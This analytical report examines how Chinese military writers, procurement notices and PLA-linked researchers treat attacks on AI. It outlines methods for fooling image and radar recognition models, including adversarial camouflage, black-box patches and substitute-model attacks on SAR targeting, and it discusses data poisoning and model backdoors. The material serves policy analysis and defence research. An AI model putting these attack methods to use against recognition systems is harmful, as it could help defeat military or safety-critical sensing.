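Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe three weaknesses that Chinese writers saw in military AI before 2021. Military AI depends on electricity, networks and command centres, which an enemy can attack with missiles, electromagnetic pulses or hacking. It performs poorly with corrupted data and may not detect disguises. It can also solve only a narrow range of problems, so a new weapon or tactic may defeat it.

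Pollpeter and Kerrigan write in their summary that Chinese writers "conclude" all this, but they cite only three articles in the footnotes. They cite one of them, by Luo Fengqi in *PLA Daily*, for all three weaknesses, and it is their only source for the claim that the defects of deep learning leave AI systems "extremely vulnerable to attacks". By comparison, 34 of the 52 articles discuss how humans and machines should work together, and 11 discuss ethics. Other articles may also mention weaknesses, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan give no count.

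The journal articles Bresnick read contain more technical detail. Some writers say that neural networks trained on too little data are easy to fool with adversarial examples. Others warn that an enemy could contaminate training data until a system makes errors or becomes useless. They point out that the more data a military has, the more it has to protect. One paper calls specialised attacks on software or hardware the Achilles heel of AI systems.

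Again, few papers support each point. Bresnick cites one paper on adversarial samples, by Zeng Zilin, which is about the US Army's use of AI. He also cites only one paper on contaminated training data, which is about how AI in intelligence work affects stability between great powers. Zeng's paper appears in more than a dozen of Bresnick's endnotes, supporting points about explainability, robustness, small datasets and much else. The paper is useful, but readers who don't check the notes could overestimate how many authors make these points.

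In his table of concerns about trust in AI, Bresnick cites 13 different papers on explainability, meaning whether people can tell why a model gave a particular answer, and only two on robustness and security, the heading that covers adversarial samples. He was giving examples, so these are minimum numbers and only a rough guide, but they suggest that PLA and industry experts worried more about AI that its own users can't understand than about AI that an enemy can fool.

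The papers Bresnick read discuss ordinary cyberattacks more. In *Foreign Affairs Review*, PLA-affiliated authors discuss a 2011 cyberattack on the American drone fleet at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. They argue that if even the most advanced military can't keep intruders out, it will be hard to stop an enemy from paralysing networks, tampering with algorithms or destroying data. Another paper says that not knowing whether an enemy is already inside the network makes it harder to trust AI. An attacker can therefore do damage without changing anything, as long as the defender suspects tampering.

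The remedies in these papers would help against intruders but not against decoys. Some authors recommend "zero trust" networks, which check every user and device each time instead of trusting those already inside. Others want to use blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter afterwards, to protect data from tampering. But if a radar records an inflatable launcher as a real one, a blockchain will faithfully preserve the mistake. (Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy report that some military data is still on paper, which at least makes it hard to hack.)

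Some of the Chinese writers Bresnick reviewed worry that decoys and camouflage can deceive Chinese sensors, and that enemy deception makes it hard to label data from a real battle correctly. The second problem is more serious for machine learning, because a mislabelled decoy can end up in the training data.

*PLA Daily* made a similar point in 2023, warning in articles Takagi read that enemy deception mixes true and false data, and that a model trained on the mixture will learn the wrong things. In a passage on ChatGPT and similar models, Takagi also reports a warning that an enemy could contaminate their data. Other claims in that passage are less accurate, such as that ChatGPT can give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. Such a model usually gives a plausible answer, which is more dangerous because an officer might believe it.

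Takagi concludes from these warnings that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limitations. The PLA does seem aware of them, but "deeply" is harder to support because Takagi counts how many articles recommend each use of AI but not how many discuss each danger, such as contaminated data. Most of the dangers he lists, including biased training data, unmanned weapons that run out of control, and violations of the laws of war, would exist even without an enemy.

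Wang and colleagues found the clearest evidence that PLA researchers have studied attacks specific to machine learning. In 2024, researchers at the PLA Army Research Institute published a paper on how to evaluate defences against backdoors in AI, which requires a better understanding of backdoors than listing them among other risks. Other authors warned that false signals, maps and videos could deceive the PLA's AI and create a new kind of fog of war. Some worried about errors that can occur without enemy action, such as hallucinations (confident false statements) and "information cocoons", in which users see only what the algorithm selects for them.

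According to Wang and colleagues, "many PLA decisionmakers are starting to recognize" such problems. It is doubtful both that this recognition is new and that many decisionmakers share it. Luo described some of the same problems in *PLA Daily* in 2020, so PLA authors had begun to recognise them well before 2024. Where Wang and colleagues name the employer of an author writing about AI's weaknesses, it is a university, college or research institute. The authors they cite from fighting units, such as an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, write about using AI to strike faster. The people who would rely on AI in a war may therefore be less worried about it than those who study it, though a handful of authors is too few to be sure.

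### One article, two readings

Wang and colleagues also report a fear that enemies might attack the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on. They cite Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie's article on counter-AI operations, which Defense One described as naming the same target but presented as a plan for attacking an opponent's AI.

Kang and Li may well have written about both attack and defence, as Chinese military articles often do. An officer who explains how to destroy a data centre is also explaining what his own side has to protect. But a reviewer who puts each article under one heading has to choose. Under "vulnerabilities" this article adds to the evidence that the PLA is worried, while under "operations", which fits its title better, it would add to the evidence that the PLA means to attack.

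Wang and colleagues also report that Kang and Li are professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University, which the earlier accounts of the article left out. The article is therefore weak evidence of planning, but it is evidence of what the army's future engineers might learn.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan came closest to describing counter-AI operations before the idea had that name. They report that Chinese writers predict AI will make it more important to deny or degrade an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Kang and Li named the same three targets in 2025, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan class attacks on them as cognitive warfare because the purpose is to distort how an enemy sees the battle. They expect the PLA to concentrate on such attacks.

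Pollpeter and Kerrigan support the point about falsifying data with two articles on conflict in cyberspace, from 2014 and early 2017. Both are older than their sample and come from a journal outside it. For a list of methods that includes tampering with the software of enemy command systems, they cite an article from December 2019, which is within their dates. In another article, a writer argues that every weapon has an Achilles heel, and that human ingenuity will degrade, control or destroy intelligent weapons. Chinese military authors were therefore discussing attacks on an opponent's AI by 2019, but the review doesn't show that this was a common theme.

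### Do PLA authors discuss escalation?

Escalation matters here because attacking an opponent's AI could cause it. An army whose early-warning system suddenly gives strange answers may think that a strike is coming and fire first. If PLA authors had studied this danger, one might expect them to advise restraint about some targets. The four reviews give different impressions:

| Review | What it reports |
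|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | Some writers say AI makes war likelier and favours striking first; none discusses how a first strike might escalate |
| Bresnick | Most of the scholars cited think AI could harm strategic stability |
| Takagi | Authors warn of unintended first strikes and of crises that move faster than political leaders |
| Wang and colleagues | Relatively little research on escalation, uncontrolled AI, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction |

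The simplest explanation, that Chinese writing changed over time, doesn't fit every article. It would require interest in escalation to appear around 2020, last until 2023 and fade in 2024. In May 2020, during the period Pollpeter and Kerrigan covered, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned in *PLA Daily* that cheap unmanned weapons would make wars start more easily. In early 2025, during the period RAND covered, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng doubted in the same newspaper that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Wang and colleagues don't cite Rong and Hu's article, although it discusses the kind of uncontrolled AI that they found missing from Chinese writing.

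The choice of sources explains much more, at least for the difference between CSET and RAND. Bresnick searched for papers on deterrence and strategic stability, and papers on those subjects usually discuss how wars start and spread. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 papers on military AI discuss escalation, and that such a search finds 40 of those 50 but only 60 of the other 950. Then 40 per cent of the papers found will discuss escalation, compared with 5 per cent of all the papers.

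(Bresnick's appendix also contains a slip. Next to the English search term "nuclear weapons" it prints the Chinese word for "deterrence". This probably made little difference even if he ran the search that way, because the Chinese for "nuclear weapon" contains the word for "weapon", which he paired with "artificial intelligence" separately.)

Wang and colleagues chose sources that are less likely to cover escalation. An engineer who writes about missile guidance in *Control Theory and Applications* has no reason to discuss how a crisis might escalate. Several of the papers that Bresnick cites on escalation and stability appeared in international relations journals such as *Foreign Affairs Review*, *International Forum* and *Global Review*, and none of these three is on the RAND list. The list also omits *National Defense Technology*, which published nine of Bresnick's 59 papers, more than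 any other journal, although Wang and colleagues cite at least two articles from it.

The PLA-affiliated researchers who wrote about the Creech attack also warned, in *Foreign Affairs Review*, that relying too much on AI could lead to inadvertent escalation. PLA authors may therefore be writing about escalation in journals that a survey of military engineering would miss. Similarly, Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may leave some of these topics to researchers outside the military. They also suggest that PLA authors may lack interest, may not appreciate the risks, or may discuss them only in classified or internal journals. They say they can't tell which explanation is right.

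Takagi probably disagrees with Wang and colleagues because they counted different things as discussion. Different sources can't fully explain the disagreement, because both used *PLA Daily*. Takagi lists dangers that authors mention, even in a single sentence of a general article, while Wang and colleagues looked for research and in-depth discussion. Both can be right if many PLA authors mention escalation but few study it. Xu and Yang's article is an example of a brief mention, since it covers five risks on part of a newspaper page.

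In the RAND paper, Wang and colleagues quote a 2024 *PLA Daily* article by Pei Shuai, Shi Haiming and a co-author, who warn that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for a "hegemonic country" to use force abroad. Bresnick would probably have counted this as concern about the outbreak of war. Wang and colleagues put it in the category of enemies that also adopt AI, which is reasonable too, since the hegemonic country is plainly the United States.

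The word "escalation" adds to the confusion because it can refer to three different dangers: a war that starts because drones are cheap, a limited war that spreads, and a machine that fires without orders. An author can worry about one while ignoring the others. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers who thought that AI would make war more likely and reward the side that strikes first. One called striking first an eternal way to win. They found no one who asked how the enemy would respond. That gap is more worrying than a general silence about AI risk, because these writers recommend striking first.

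Two papers suggested that cyberattacks could start or escalate wars. A reviewer of Bresnick's draft also doubted that this worry was Chinese in origin, commenting that Chinese defence analysts rarely discuss a cyberattack leading to physical fighting and that one of the authors may have been repeating American ideas. Bresnick printed this objection in an endnote.

The four reviews differ mostly because the reviewers searched different sources and counted different things. A change over time is still possible, but detecting it would require applying the same search and definition to the same publications for each year, which none of the reviews does. Some Chinese experts do seem to be concerned about escalation, but little of that concern seems to appear in the PLA's engineering literature.

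### What the counts can prove

Bresnick selected his 59 papers because they discuss obstacles, so a better measure of how common such discussion is would be their share of the 130 papers he judged relevant, which is 45 per cent. The other 71 had no discussion of obstacles that he thought worth including. He also found that most experts who discuss AI's shortcomings question whether anyone can use it responsibly and effectively. This is weak evidence of what most Chinese defence experts think, because people who don't see serious shortcomings are less likely to write about them.

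Bresnick doesn't claim otherwise. He wanted to know which problems Chinese experts see, so it made sense to read papers about problems. It would be a mistake to quote his results as if they came from an opinion poll.

One article that explains backdoors correctly is enough to show that at least one PLA author understands them, but failing to find such an article proves much less. If a reviewer reads n randomly chosen articles and none mentions a topic, the topic could still appear in up to about 3/n of all articles, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For 100 articles, that is 3 per cent. In a newspaper that prints 370 theory articles a year, it would be about 11 articles, or nearly one a month. The RAND articles were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

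A count also gives every article the same weight, regardless of its quality and whether it reports something new or repeats a foreign finding. In the CNA sample, an article by a computer scientist counts the same as one whose author reported that the United States had used a "brain-control weapon" to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007, and that Russia had developed a "zombie gun".

Some authors also stand to gain from reporting problems. Bresnick's most detailed evidence that Chinese sensors are poor comes from the vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who wants the government to fund sensor companies. He may be right, but he would probably have asked for funding even if the sensors were better.

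None of the reviewers measured how influential each author was. Wang and colleagues explain that the articles they reviewed were too new to judge by citations, the usual academic measure, and that even a much-cited paper may have no effect on military practice. Takagi relies on the authority of *PLA Daily*, which doesn't show which of the 132 articles a general read or agreed with. The reviewers therefore can't tell whether a warning changed a training programme.

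The reviews also show that awareness of AI's dangers does not necessarily make the PLA cautious. Takagi asks why the PLA goes ahead with AI when its writers see so many problems, and he finds an answer in their belief that AI will bring entirely new forms of war. One article compares today's difficulties to horse manure in early twentieth-century London, where 300,000 horses worked in the streets. The city never solved the manure problem, which disappeared when cars replaced the horses. The article argues that new forms of war may likewise make many old military problems irrelevant.

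The comparison with cars is a strange source of reassurance for an army worried about attacks on AI. Cars got rid of horse manure by replacing horses, but a force that relies more on AI gives its enemy more AI to attack. An author can find the comparison reassuring and still describe poisoned data accurately, so we couldn't judge how far the PLA will trust AI from even a perfect count of warnings.

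The newest article in any of the four samples dates from July 2025. Since then, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran has given PLA authors a large new example to discuss. Liu reported that *PLA Daily* called it a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare. A review of articles from 2026 might find more enthusiasm than the earlier reviews did, or more interest in how Iran could have made the American systems fail.

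## What the PLA tries to buy

Purchasing records are a better test of the PLA's intent than essays, because a purchase uses up money and somebody has to write down what the product should do and when it should arrive. An officer can write an article in *PLA Daily* recommending that the PLA poison an opponent's training data, but the article doesn't commit the PLA to spending anything. In *Harnessed Lightning*, a study for CSET, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) reason that a military clearly finds a product useful if it spends limited money on it. They distinguish requests, which show what a unit wants, from award notices, which name the company that won the job and so are also some evidence of capability.

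Corruption makes purchases a somewhat less clear guide to what the PLA wants. If an officer buys a system because the seller bribed him, the purchase reflects his interests rather than the PLA's. In December 2025 the PLA publicly asked for tip-offs about irregular purchases by air force units, its first such appeal about a single branch, according to The Star's *China’s military calls for tip-offs as it targets corruption in air force* (2025).

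Foreigners can read some of these records because the PLA needs private companies to see them. The PLA set up a procurement website partly to help these companies enter the defence market, as International Business Times' *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* reported at the time. Analysts collect the notices and pick out the ones about AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 18,354 public equipment contracts for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and got 523 results. They removed 180 by hand, because searching for a word like "learning" also returns contracts for military education. For later studies, CSET's researchers combined keywords with a language model that judged whether each notice concerned AI.

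### Nine thousand requests

The largest of these studies, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), is based on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to translate the requests into English, then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance, targeting and influence operations, and left most requests about robots, autonomous vehicles and training for later studies.

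Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had delivery deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapons system. One unit wanted software to predict the course of political events from news and other online sources, and another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many requests concerned finding submarines, where the PLA is weak and the United States is strong.

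Probasco and colleagues didn't count the requests by type, because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. Their study can therefore show that the PLA made a given type of request, but not how often.

### Very little aimed at an opponent's models

Probasco and colleagues describe requests for tools for jamming and for deceiving people, but no request for a tool to fool or poison an opponent's AI or plant a backdoor in it.

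The jamming requests include a library of algorithms for interfering with communications, research on identifying signals to jam, and AI tools to detect and disrupt satellite links. Kang and Li would call some of this soft kill. Cutting a drone's link separates it from a human pilot as well as from a model running elsewhere, so the PLA would want these tools even if its opponents had no AI.

The deepfake requests are detailed. One was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library. Users could then replace the faces in a video or generate whole scenes with sound. Another request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. In a separate document, the PLA sought portable systems to use alongside translation loudspeakers and drones that make public announcements. These requests are good evidence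 that the PLA wants to deceive people, including people inside China. A forged video could also mislead an intelligence model that summarises foreign broadcasts, but Probasco and colleagues mention no request for that purpose.

More recent requests follow the same pattern. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, describes a notice from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a practice network where hackers train. The range had to work with DeepSeek's language model and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. Both units wanted to use AI as a weapon, but the cyber range could still matter for attacks on AI, since an attacker would have to break into a military's closed archive of radar images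 before poisoning it.

A request from May 2025 is harder to interpret. A PLA laboratory wanted sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy, for "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modelling. If this means modelling how objects look to radar and heat sensors, the results would help the PLA recognise foreign vehicles and disguise its own.

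Requests for attacks on AI models were probably rare or absent among the public notices that Probasco and colleagues read. They were surprised by how openly the PLA asked for sensitive things, such as tools for offensive cyber operations and for targeting satellites, and they would probably have mentioned a request to poison American training data if they had seen one.

The PLA may be acquiring tools for attacking AI systems without publishing requests for them. It publishes requests to reach companies it doesn't normally deal with, but a tool for attacking a particular foreign system would depend on secret intelligence about that system, so the PLA would more likely give the work to a trusted institute. Also, the requests in the study date from before May 2025, when Kang and Li's article on counter-AI operations appeared. If the article led to any purchases, they would be in later records.

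CSET's definition of AI-related purchases also limits what this study can show about counter-AI buying. The definition covers purchases that may help to develop or deploy AI, including hardware and data. Camouflage nets and inflatable launchers contain no AI, so they would not count even if a unit ordered them specifically to fool American image recognition. The search was therefore suited to finding software for attacking models, which is the difficult part of Kang and Li's list, but likely to miss decoys and camouflage, which are much easier to use.

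### Protecting the PLA's own AI

The PLA's clearest request for models that resist deception is for face recognition at doors and gates. It wanted cameras with "anti-spoofing features" and systems that check for "liveness", meaning that a living person and not a photograph is in front of the camera. Someone at the PLA therefore understands that people will try to fool its recognition software. But commercial face recognition needs the same protection, and these checks would not protect a missile's target-recognition software.

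Other requests were meant to make military sensors harder to fool. One was for better recognition of camouflaged personnel, and others were for technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. The PLA also asked for algorithms to counteract enemy jamming. To detect deepfakes, one unit wanted four different models and three benchmark datasets for testing them. Using several detectors makes sense because a forger who can get past one may still fail against another.

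Probasco and colleagues also list requests for AI tools to detect "cyber backdoors", which are easy to mistake for backdoors in AI. A cyber backdoor is a hidden way into a computer or network, and a security program can look for it in code or traffic. A backdoor in a trained model is spread across the model's millions of numbers, and the code that runs the model may show no sign of it. A tool built to detect cyber backdoors would normally miss it.

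The study mentions no request to check training data for poisoning or to test a military model with adversarial examples. *PLA Daily* had warned about "toxic data" as early as 2020, so the absence of such requests is odd. The PLA may do this testing in its own laboratories or include it in larger contracts. If it does neither, the software for predicting political events is an obvious weak point, because an opponent could influence it by publishing false news.

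### Earlier contracts

CSET's 2021 study used contracts from April to November 2020, when the PLA was buying much less sophisticated AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues found 343 AI-related contracts, 1.9 per cent of the public equipment contracts in their sample. Some of the buyers were state-owned arms companies, whose purchases appear in the PLA's records. The contracts that gave a price averaged about $240,000. The largest group, 121 contracts, was for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, followed by 63 for intelligence and surveillance and 38 for maintenance and logistics.

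Only 29 contracts, or 8 per cent, concerned information and electronic warfare, and many of those had little to do with attack. Fedasiuk and colleagues' examples include switching equipment for fibre-optic lines, a "smart pressurizer" and a terminal for collecting environmental noise. Another example, research on how to test a microwave jamming drone, is much more relevant. They also mention contracts for "electromagnetic weapon" payloads that swarms of small drones could carry. These would be useful against an opponent's sensors and networks, and might disable the computers that run its AI.

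Fedasiuk and colleagues write in their conclusion that "a plurality" of the PLA's equipment contracts relate to information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, but they counted four times as many contracts for vehicles. Anyone who quotes only the conclusion will think the PLA was putting far more effort into jamming and blinding opponents than the contracts show.

They also noticed that the PLA was copying the American networks it planned to attack, and it was unclear how the PLA would protect its own. One option was to run AI on the vehicle or satellite itself, which helps against jamming but not against decoys.

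*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. Its focus is who supplies the PLA, so it describes only a small share of the contracts. Two of the contracts it describes come closer to attacks on models than anything in the other two CSET studies.

Tsinghua University won a contract for software whose title McFaul and colleagues translate as "AI Adversarial Virtual Target Generation Software for UAVs". In machine learning, "adversarial" would suggest fake targets that fool a drone's recognition model. But the Chinese word, *duikang* (对抗), also means confrontation, and the PLA uses it for exercises in which one side fights another, so the software might simply create opponents for simulated drones. McFaul and colleagues suggest that it could help to stress-test drones' targeting systems, which would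 make it a protective tool. The original title also has "XX" just before "AI". CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* notes that the PLA censored parts of its 2020 notices with strings of Xs, so the Xs here may well replace the system's name.

Beijing Jiaotong University's contract was for a module to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and an environment for verifying it. Such a module estimates how far to trust a model's decision, for example in a situation unlike anything in its training. McFaul and colleagues think it was probably for assessing robustness. It could help a commander notice that something is wrong, whether the cause is an enemy or unfamiliar weather.

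### Products said to counter AI

Companies also sell things that the PLA could use against an opponent's AI. Defense One listed several in 2025 under the heading of "counter-AI products". It names no military buyer for any of them, and it doesn't quote any maker as using that label. What each product does is a better guide to whether it was made with AI in mind:

| Product | Maker | Made with AI in mind? |
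|---|---|---|
| Camouflage against radar, heat sensors and cameras | Huaqin Technology | Probably not; it hides things from people too |
| Nets, stealth coatings, smoke generators, signature simulators | Yangzhou Spark | Probably not |
| Inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts | JX Gauss | Probably not |
| False radar signals and radar decoy rounds | Chengdu M&S Electronics | No; they work on ordinary radar |
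| Communications-jamming simulators | Balu Electronics | No |
| Software that searches for inputs that fool a model | RealAI | Yes |
| Tools that watch a model's inputs and outputs for attacks | Tencent Cloud, Qi'anxin | Yes, to protect it |

Multispectral camouflage, which hides an object from several kinds of sensor at once, is useful whether a person or a program looks at the picture. To show that a net was made against AI, its maker would have to design the pattern using a recognition model and then measure how often models miss a vehicle under it. Defense One reports no such test. (Academic researchers in China do work on fooling recognition systems, but that doesn't mean their patterns are on the nets.)

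The inflatable radar vehicles are more interesting because some of their parts move by remote control. A model that analyzes video, or compares pictures taken minutes apart, might learn to tell real radars from motionless balloons, but a patient human analyst would notice the difference too. The older products could still work against AI. Decoys reportedly fooled AI-assisted targeting in a Chinese exercise, and their catalogue description would not have affected the result.

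The jamming simulators are even less clearly weapons against AI. According to Defense One, Balu's simulators create complex electromagnetic environments and interference against several targets. Armies commonly use such simulators to test their own radios and train operators. They might help a unit prepare to overload an opponent's software, but a simulator isn't a jammer that can do so at a useful range.

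Only the software deals with how models fail. RealAI's RealSafe automatically creates test cases meant to fool a model and measures how well the model withstands them. Tencent Cloud has a programme for red-teaming large language models, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It also sells tools that block malicious prompts, tainted data and leaks. Qi'anxin sells tools that simulate attacks and monitor for tampering.

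Defense One argues that such products also teach their users how to attack an opponent's models. That is true of the methods, since a program that finds inputs to fool a Chinese model could do the same to a foreign one. But such a program normally needs to send the model many inputs and see the answers. The PLA can do this with a public chatbot or a captured drone, but for software inside an American command post it would have to rely on a substitute model.

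Qi'anxin's group does have military business. SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports that the PLA has suspended or barred more than a dozen security companies since 2024 for misconduct in bidding, and names a Qi'anxin subsidiary among the firms involved. It also describes Qi'anxin's investments in companies linked to known Chinese hacking groups. These connections could help testing software reach people who attack foreign systems, but they don't show that it has.

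### What the records leave out

About a quarter of the 66,207 records in the 2021 study were classified as confidential or secret, and outsiders could see little more than their titles. According to the study, the PLA classified 52 per cent of the notices stating a requirement, which reveal the most about intent, but only 12 per cent of the notices announcing an award. Analysts who count public awards therefore miss much of what the PLA most wanted to keep secret. The figures also leave out any purchase that never reached the database.

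A request may also not lead to a working system. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell which requests did, or whether the PLA adopted the results. WireScreen, a data company that studied the PLA's attempts to buy American chips, found failed tenders, supplier shortages, and buyers who disguised what they were ordering. Software for attacking a foreign model could also arrive on time but work only on the model its makers had tested it on.

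Checking other people's findings is difficult too. In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents, from the previous six months, for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to Taipei Times (2025), though its own review of procurement notices and patents found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei's chips. CSET published the 343 contracts behind its 2021 study, so anyone can dispute how it classified them. For the 2026 study, it withheld references to individual requests because they were sensitive and no longer online, though readers can ask the researchers about a source.

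Access to procurement information has narrowed for several reasons. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reports that the PLA dropped a tendering company that had sent procurement information by email and the messaging app WeChat. The company was buying for the Strategic Support Force, which then handled much of the PLA's cyber and electronic warfare and so was a likely customer for tools to attack AI. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, from the German research institute MERICS, found that the authorities share less information and make commercial data providers restrict foreign users. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, examines Chinese government websites that block visitors from abroad.

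Some PLA procurement notices are still public, since McFaul and Bresnick found requests for American chips in records from 2026. But if these notices become rarer, analysts will find it hard to tell whether the PLA has lost interest in something or has stopped advertising it.

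## What Chinese military researchers study

Purchase requests show what the PLA wants. Technical papers are better evidence of whether its researchers could build a tool for attacking AI, because the researchers have to carry out an attack and report how often it worked. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and its National University of Defense Technology have published attacks on image recognition since at least 2021. They ran most of their tests on computers, and one of the few physical tests used a toy car.

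### Hiding a car from a camera

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) has eight authors, seven from the Academy of Military Science and one from Zhejiang University. It presents a camouflage pattern intended to hide a car from object detectors, which are programs that locate and label things in a picture. Earlier patterns covered only parts of the car or repeated one small patch, and they tended to fail when the camera moved, the car was far away or something stood in front of it. The new pattern covered the whole body except the windows, tyres and lights.

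The researchers used a program that paints a pattern onto a 3D model of a car, puts the car into a simulated street scene and runs a detector on the resulting picture. The program then adjusts the paint to lower the detector's confidence, and repeats this over 12,500 pictures. It also penalises abrupt changes of colour so the pattern looks more natural. The researchers designed the pattern against one detector and tested it on four others, which is a fair test of whether it works on models it wasn't made for.

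For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on an office laser printer, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each detector correctly found the car.

| Detector | Simulated car, plain | Simulated car, camouflaged | Toy car, plain | Toy car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92 | 32 | 100 | 65 |
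| Faster R-CNN | 86 | 34 | 89 | 24 |
| SSD | 82 | 29 | 78 | 29 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89 | 31 | 97 | 29 |

The pattern clearly works on models it wasn't designed for, but YOLO-V5 still found the toy in nearly two thirds of the photographs, and a drone that circles a vehicle gets many chances to detect it. The paper also reports an average drop of 56.02 percentage points in simulation, but that is the midpoint between the largest and smallest drops. The average of all four is 55.84, a negligible difference. Wang and colleagues write that they used a toy because of limited funds and conditions, which is surprising from the PLA's leading research academy.

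*CNCA* (2024) later compared several camouflage methods in simulation and found the 2021 pattern only slightly better than random camouflage. It attributes this to the way the older method draws the car, which can't reproduce complicated surroundings. Its authors had a reason to make the older method look bad because they were promoting a rival, but the 2021 paper had treated earlier methods the same way. Success rates for these attacks depend heavily on who sets up the test, so the 2021 figures might have overstated how well the pattern would work on army trucks.

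*Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022), a later paper by researchers at the same two institutions, describes a pattern meant to fool both human eyes and detectors. This would matter to an army because a garish pattern that hides a truck from software will attract the attention of any soldier who looks at the picture.

*Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then dropped the assumption that the attacker can see inside the model. The researchers covered a simulated vehicle with ordinary pictures arranged like graffiti, checked the detector's output, and kept the arrangements that worked best. Detection performance fell by an average of 74.29 per cent across four common detectors. All tests were digital or simulated, and the attacker still needs to be able to query a detector.

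### Fooling radar without the opponent's data

A team at the National University of Defense Technology studied how well attacks work against software that recognises vehicles in synthetic-aperture radar images when the attacker has neither the opponent's model nor its data. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier studies had used either the target model itself or real images like those it was trained on. Militaries protect both, but an army knows the shape of its own vehicles, so it can compute approximate radar images of them and train a substitute model on these synthetic images.

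The researchers used 1,345 pairs of real and synthetic images published by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The images show ten kinds of vehicle, five American and five of Soviet design. The researchers trained eleven target models on the real images, and each recognised at least 99.7 per cent of real vehicles correctly. They then altered the images by at most 16/255 (about 6 per cent) of the brightness range and counted how often the models misidentified the vehicle.

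The best of six standard attacks succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time when the substitute model was trained on real images, but the best result was only 42.5 per cent when it was trained on synthetic ones. Each attack lost more than 40 per cent of its success rate.

The weighted-sum model used earlier to explain adversarial examples shows why. The full effect, ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), depends on knowing whether each weight is positive or negative, and an attacker with a substitute has to guess the signs. If all the weights are the same size and he guesses a share p of the signs correctly, the total falls by only

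(2p − 1) × ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

Guessing 60 per cent of the signs correctly gives a fifth of the full effect, and guessing half correctly gives none. But an image has so many pixels that a fifth may be enough. Peng and colleagues made a similar measurement in real networks, comparing which changes would do the most damage to the substitute and to the targets. For most image pairs, these changes matched slightly better than chance would predict. The researchers then adjusted the substitute so that the most damaging changes stayed stable when they added noise to the synthetic images. They report that this made the attacks significantly more successful, although the adjustment used none of the real data.

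The stated purpose is defensive. A military testing its own software knows its vehicles, radar and algorithms, so it can simulate a strong attacker. The same method would suit the PLA if it wanted to hide its tanks from an American radar satellite, since it would have exact models of the tanks but no access to the American software. Peng and colleagues note that an attacker could work out the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle from intelligence and the signals it receives.

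However, the experiment altered finished images. On a battlefield, the attacker would have to change the radar echoes, for example with extra reflectors or a jammer, so that the opponent's processing turns them into the right pattern. This requires detailed knowledge of how the radar forms its images. It is as much an electronic warfare problem as a machine learning one, and the PLA has long experience in electronic warfare.

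### Ships, aircraft and people seen from above

Civilian Chinese universities have published a lot of newer work on images from satellites and drones. Some of these universities do defence research, but none belongs to the PLA.

*Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to hide ships from detection software in overhead images. The researchers work at Henan University and at Beihang University, where the lead author has a post in a national laboratory on aircraft control. They added small patches to images from a public collection of 1,061. Patches designed for a known detector hid 49 to 58 per cent of the ships. Random patches hid 7 to 11 per cent, so the designed patches did more than cover part of the ship. Patches used on a different-sized detector from the same family succeeded 31 to 50 per cent of the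 time. The researchers call their success rate relatively low, and explain that a patch is small next to a ship and can't easily cover the features that identify it.

Aircraft may be easier to disguise with small, single-colour squares than with an intricate pattern, because the squares are easier to print and attach. In *ColorFD* (2026), Guo, Qiu and colleagues at Beijing University of Chemical Technology used several such squares and needed only the detector's output to choose their positions and colours. They also tested the squares on physical objects and report that the effect carried over to real photographs. They mention national defence as one use of the detectors but present their method as a way to evaluate the detectors' robustness.

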